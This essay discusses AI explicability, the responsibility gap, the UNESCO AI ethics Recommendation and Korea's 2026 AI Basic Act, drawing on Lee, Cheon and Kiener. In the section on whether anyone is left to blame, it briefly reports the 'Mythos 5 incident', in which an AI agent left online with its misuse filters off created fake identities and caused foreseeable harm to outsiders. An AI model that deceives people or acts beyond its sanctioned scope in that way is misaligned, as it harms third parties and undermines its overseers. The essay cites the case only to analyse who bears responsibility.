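Hyundeuk Cheon, a philosopher at Seoul National University, agrees with Lee that transparency needn't always take priority. Cheon uses the term "explicability", which covers both how an algorithm works and who is responsible for the way it works. Making algorithms explicable is a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless something more important overrides it. Similarly, a promise to meet a friend no longer binds you if a stranger needs to be driven to hospital.

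According to Cheon, accuracy may override the duty in medical diagnosis, and speed may override it in emergency response or financial trading. Unlike UNESCO, Cheon thus counts efficiency as a possible reason to override the duty. But the duty gives way only for a good reason, and any trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it. The second condition is demanding because, in the invented hospital, it would mean asking patients whether they would rather have the extra ten diagnoses or a model that doctors can explain.

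Cheon argues that the purpose of explicability is both to help the people who use an algorithm make their own decisions and to give the people affected by those decisions good grounds for trust. A doctor who receives a skin cancer diagnosis from a model, without knowing how the model works or when it fails, has little basis for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis and can hardly take responsibility for it in front of her patient. In *The AI Decision-making Dilemma*, an article for the Goethe-Institut, Cheon connects this opacity with the responsibility gap, in which an AI causes harm and it seems that no one can fairly be blamed.

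The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that reliability matters more than explanation in medicine. Cheon partly agrees. Doctors can prescribe a pill without knowing its mechanism if tests have shown it to be safe and effective and doctors know when not to use it. A diagnostic model might qualify on the same terms. Before the scanner changed, the model in the invented hospital met the first condition but not the second, since nobody knew that a new scanner would disrupt it.

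Cheon holds that trust requires more than reliability. A person who breaks a promise betrays someone, whereas a clock that stops only disappoints its owner. Trustworthy agents must be competent and must also respond to the fact that others are counting on them. Software can't respond in this way, but the people and institutions around it can. This is close to Lee's broad sense of an AI system. It also suggests that an applicant who is refused a loan should look to the bank for reasons, whatever software the bank used.

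The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) disagreed. He thought explanations should go to the loan officer, because an applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income can't judge whether that was a fair ground for refusal. Cheon replies that an explanation may be necessary without being sufficient. This seems right, and an applicant can often do more with a reason than Robbins allows. She may not know how banks ought to weigh debt, but she knows whether she has the debt, and she can take the figure to someone who understands lending.

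Telling people that an AI is involved is easier than explaining its decisions, and it doesn't make the model less accurate. In his 2024 brief, Lee reads UNESCO's readiness assessment as treating such notice as essential even when the AI fairly clearly helps the citizen. Giving reasons is harder because the most accurate model may not supply them. Whether people should get them anyway depends partly on whom the accuracy benefits. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, so she may sensibly prefer a more accurate model to one that is easier to understand. A bank's more accurate model mainly reduces the bank's losses. It may also approve some good borrowers whom a simpler model would refuse, but that does little for an applicant whom it has refused by mistake and who can't find out what to challenge.

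Governments moved towards this view between the draft and the final text. UNESCO's draft of September 2020 gave people a right to know when an algorithm was behind a decision and to request information about it. Under the adopted version, people should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights or freedoms, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. The general level of transparency may vary with the context, but the demand for reasons has no exception for accuracy. The adopted text also calls for a "meaningful explanation" with any decision whose effects on the user are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise risky, which would include many diagnoses.

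None of this requires tracing every cause. A doctor can't list the events in her brain that led her to suspect cancer, but she can point to a shadow on the scan and order a biopsy. With a semi-transparent model, she can still give her patient reasons of that kind, which the patient can check with another doctor. A court or a bank often has no such test, because it bases its decision on the prediction itself. If its most accurate model can't provide a reason that a defendant or borrower could contest, the court or bank should use a less accurate model that can.

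## 2020 to 2026: who answers for an AI system

A borrower who learns why a bank refused her a loan still needs someone who is obliged to respond to her. The bank may have bought its model from a software company that trained it on a credit agency's records. If the refusal was a mistake, any of the three may have contributed to it.

In his commentary, Lee explains that the drafting group wrote about "AI systems" and their life cycle, rather than just "AI", because AI has social effects only in combination with people and institutions. A credit model on a researcher's laptop, for example, doesn't affect loan applicants until a bank connects it to an application form and tells staff to follow the result. Working out who is responsible for a refused loan therefore requires looking at everyone involved, not only the programmers.

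The UNESCO Recommendation, as adopted by governments, counts financing, trade and maintenance as parts of the AI life cycle and includes universities among its "AI actors". Lee notes in a 2024 brief that other international documents mostly avoided the term "AI actor" because its scope is so vague. He thinks this breadth makes the Recommendation more useful in practice. It also leaves much to be worked out about who has which duties, since an investor and a chatbot user can hardly have the same ones.

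Lee's remarks on developers, users and institutions are scattered through the commentary, the Rathenau interview and the brief. He doesn't divide those duties by party himself, so the grouping here is a reconstruction.

### Developers and the choice of a target

The most useful case about developers in the Rathenau Instituut interview is the delinquency project. Its engineers tried to reduce late nights without testing whether late nights cause delinquency.

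A hypothetical example shows how the engineers could have gone wrong. Of 1,000 teenagers, 200 come from homes with serious conflict. Half of those 200 are regularly awake after midnight, compared with 80 of the other 800. Whatever time they go to bed, 20% of the teenagers from troubled homes break the law, and 2.5% of the others do. Of the 180 who stay up late, 22 (12%) are therefore offenders, against 38 (5%) of the 820 who don't. The late group is more than twice as likely to offend, which seems to support the engineers' hunch. But bedtime has no effect on offending in this example, so sending everyone to bed at eleven would still leave 60 offenders.

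A model with data only on bedtimes and offences couldn't show this. Somebody would have to collect information about the homes, or try the measure on some teenagers and not on others.

Even if the research had confirmed the hunch, the government would have had to decide whether fewer offences justified keeping teenagers from evening jobs and late study. It might also have preferred another target, such as fewer teenagers living in frightening homes. The engineers should answer for the untested assumption, and the government, which started the project, should answer for the target. Lee puts much of the blame on a technical mindset and suspects that turning everything into an optimisation problem is slightly characteristic of South Korea. This is rather lenient on the officials, because they will probably get an engineering answer if they give a social problem to engineers alone.

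### Users who defer to the machine

Lee warns users that people may come to defer to a reliable machine as they would to a superior, and he points to the risk in energy and military systems.

Such deference needn't come from laziness. In an imaginary power company control room, software makes 100,000 recommendations a year and gets 100 of them wrong. A skilled operator spots 90 of the errors and wrongly doubts only 2% of the 99,900 sound recommendations. That still makes 1,998 false alarms, so about 96% of her doubts are mistaken. After a few months, she and her manager may reasonably conclude that the software is more reliable than she is. Yet she catches one real error for every 23 or so checks, which is worthwhile if an error could black out a city. Whether she keeps checking depends largely on her employer, who can pay for the time or penalise her for the false alarms. If she stops checking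 and an error causes a blackout, it would be unfair to blame her alone.

The military case is worse because there may be no time to check. UNESCO says that, as a rule, life and death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems". An officer who approves every target the software proposes may have stopped deciding, even though he hasn't formally ceded the decision. Requiring a human to approve each strike doesn't prevent this.

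Lee also worries that people will trust AI in one field because it has worked in another. He told the Rathenau Instituut that AI can react faster and more objectively than a human driver, but that success in one area does not guarantee success in the next. He called the idea of using AI to mitigate social conflicts "scary and rather crazy".

Lee thinks human judgement can be biased too, so he doesn't conclude that people should rely on it instead of AI. His example is the writer Malcolm Gladwell, a committed opponent of racism, who found in an experiment that he involuntarily reacted more strongly to black people than to white people. Lee thinks discussions of AI dwell too much on the machines' biases, when machines could also help people discover their own. In his view, the greatest benefits come from people and AI working together. This requires users to have some idea of when the machine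 is likely to be wrong and when they are, as well as being ready to switch it off.

### Institutions and rules that change

Lee recommends adaptive governance, in which authorities revise the rules for a technology as they learn more about it and fit them to local conditions. He would let companies regulate themselves before governments impose hard rules.

Recent history partly supports this. According to Lee's brief, people who discussed AI ethics in 2021 mostly wanted developers to build unbiased and trustworthy systems. After ChatGPT appeared, attention turned to safety and to what users understood. The European Union had to add a new category for generative AI to a law it was already drafting. A law passed two years earlier might not have covered the technology most people now think of as AI. However, this is a reason to make laws easy to amend, and it doesn't show that companies should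 operate without them in the meantime.

In a related criticism of technology assessment, Lee argues that assessors can't sort a technology's effects into "positive" and "negative" in advance, because the same effect may be good for one person and bad for another. A navigation app may shorten a driver's journey by sending traffic past other people's homes, and assessors can't know whose homes those will be.

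In 2024 the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government research body, completed the final version of its framework for ethical impact assessment. The framework still calls for a list of an AI service's positive and negative effects, with strategies to promote the good ones and reduce the bad. In the brief, Lee treats it as a leading example of Korea carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation and doesn't repeat his earlier criticism of such sorting. He could defend the framework by arguing that assessors look at particular services, which are easier to judge than a whole technology. They can also assess a service after release, when some of the effects are known, although Lee considers the design stage ideal.

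Who takes part in an assessment also matters. In 2023 the National Information Society Agency, another public body, tested a social impact assessment on AI in health care and finance, and questioned providers and experts. Its plan for 2024, on education and transport, added ordinary citizens. KISTEP's assessment that year was about trustworthy and safe AI, and Lee expected it to combine expert analysis with public discussion. The assessors concentrated on examples people could easily picture, such as medical AI and humanoid robots.

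Lee wants ethical impact assessment to help companies by identifying weaknesses and remedies, which he thinks is more useful than giving companies a score. A company that wants to improve would probably prefer this. But someone already harmed by a company's service needs to find out what the company knew and what it did about it.

Lee also worries about "data sovereignty", which he describes as a personal concern. The term usually means a country's authority over the data that its people and institutions produce. In the Rathenau interview, he said that Korea sympathises with African countries on this issue. Data sovereignty affects who can be held accountable, because a regulator may be unable to inspect a model that a foreign company trained abroad on local data. But sovereignty belongs to states, which can also misuse data. The teenagers whose sleep and exercise the Korean engineers recorded,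 for example, needed protection from a project that their own government had started.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

If everyone along the chain shares responsibility, each party can blame the others. Cheon gives the example of a military drone that kills civilians. The developer and the commander may both say that they didn't order the strike, and nobody can hold the drone accountable, which leaves a responsibility gap.

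The argument for such gaps usually rests on two conditions for blame, which Kiener calls the control condition and the epistemic condition in *AI and Responsibility*. Roughly, people are to blame only if they had control over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing. When a model is hard to control and understand, it can seem that nobody meets either condition.

A paper in a Sogang University journal, *‘인공지능의 책임’ 쟁점에 대한 비판적 고찰* (2023), examines the causal and epistemic arguments for the gap and argues that many scholars accept it too easily. This criticism seems fair. A man who lets a dangerous dog off its lead in a park can't control or predict whom it bites, but he is still responsible because he controlled the lead and knew that dangerous dogs bite.

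Much the same applies to the Mythos 5 incident. AISI had left the agent online with its misuse filters off, so harm to outsiders was foreseeable, even if the fake identities weren't. Anthropic had trained a model that would behave this way. Both bear some responsibility, and neither's mistake fully excuses the other.

Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the gap to either of two older problems. One is "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them individually responsible. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a gap. These views fit well with Lee's account of AI systems, since he expects to find several responsible parties. But a victim who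 has to pursue six organisations, each of which admits to a sixth of the fault, can be nearly as badly off as one who finds nobody responsible.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when everybody was careful. Suppose the credit agency, the software company and the bank all met reasonable standards, and the model still rejected a good borrower. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but she has still lost the loan. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) summarises an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who suggests asking which agents causally contributed to an outcome and leaving aside whether they deserve praise or punishment. The law already does something like this when it makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, however careful they were. Cheon would also consider the chain of command, what made it possible to use the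 technology, and who benefits from it. By the last test, the bank should compensate the borrower because it uses the model to make money.

Some claimed gaps in responsibility are excuses. Cheon describes Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded teacher in Washington, DC, who lost her job after an evaluation system gave her a low score. The school authorities could explain the score only by saying that the algorithm had computed it. But they had decided to act on it, so they were the ones who dismissed her.

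Under the UNESCO Recommendation, responsibility and liability for decisions based on an AI system must always be attributable in the end to AI actors, "corresponding to their role in the life cycle". Where necessary, states should introduce new liability rules or clarify the old ones. Neither the Recommendation nor Lee explains how to divide liability between the roles. This year's Korean principles, issued jointly by the relevant ministries (관계부처 합동), add that no single party can solve AI's problems alone. That is true of preventing harm, but it is a poor guide to compensation, because an injured person needs one party that has to deal with her claim and can then recover the money from the others.

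### Soft rules and the companies

An obvious objection to starting with self-regulation is that soft rules favour companies, since a company can help write a voluntary code and then ignore it once following it becomes expensive. Lee replies that rules work only when those bound by them accept them.

He has a point, because no regulator can watch every engineer, and a company that resents a rule will look for ways round it. But acceptance often comes after enforcement. Many drivers disliked seat-belt laws and now put on a belt without thinking. The rules also affect borrowers and patients, so their acceptance matters too.

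Lee's brief contains a better answer to the objection, although it weakens his own reply. He writes that large AI companies may welcome strict regulation that only they can afford, as a way of "kicking away the ladder" from later competitors. Even without that motive, they may join international talks early to get rules they can accept. He offers this as a personal view, and he expects companies to keep taking part. If he is right, hard rules, too, can favour big companies, so a company's acceptance of a rule is weak evidence that the rule protects anyone else.

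By the time of the brief, Lee saw less room for self-regulation than before. He wrote that in 2023 the leading AI countries came to see grave risks in leaving the largest generative models to companies alone. After an American executive order that year and the European Union's AI Act in 2024, he considered some regulation a fixed part of international governance. He was too confident about the United States, where President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

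### Korea's AI Basic Act

In the 2024 brief, Lee advised on Korea's own law while it was still a bill. He wanted the law to draw on UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and a World Bank assessment of digital government. He also urged caution about requirements unique to Korea, because Korean companies would face higher costs than their foreign rivals. ScholarWorks lists two later pieces by title alone, a November 2024 piece on the tasks of Korea's AI ethics and trustworthiness forum and a July 2025 talk, "From Model to Governance".

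The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026) described it as the world's first comprehensive AI law to come fully into force. The Act covers businesses that develop AI and businesses that build products or services on AI developed by others. Their duties apply when they supply high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026).

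Suppliers of high-impact or generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with it, and must label what generative AI produces. "High-impact" covers uses that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, including energy supply, medical care, hiring and lending. Suppliers of high-impact AI must manage the risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records, but they only have to make an effort to carry out an impact assessment. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

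The Act therefore covers energy, one of the two fields that Lee singled out in his warning about deference. It exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, which excludes much of the other field. It also does not cover the whole chain. An employer that buys a tool to screen job applicants counts as a user of the product, so the duties fall on the supplier. But the employer decides whether to follow the tool's advice, and Lee considers that decision part of the AI system.

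Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), Yang Seung-yeop (양승엽) finds that it combines a European concern for basic rights with an American concern for industry, but leans towards industry. Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar think the regulatory part is too heavy. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, they argue that the Act's reporting duties will produce more paperwork than accountability.

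Kim and Omaar want to lighten the burden on business, but their point about accountability should also worry people who want stricter rules. A supplier can file every document the Act requires without owing anything to the person its product has harmed. The Act has no compensation rules of its own, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool has to rely on ordinary civil law and work out for herself whom to sue.
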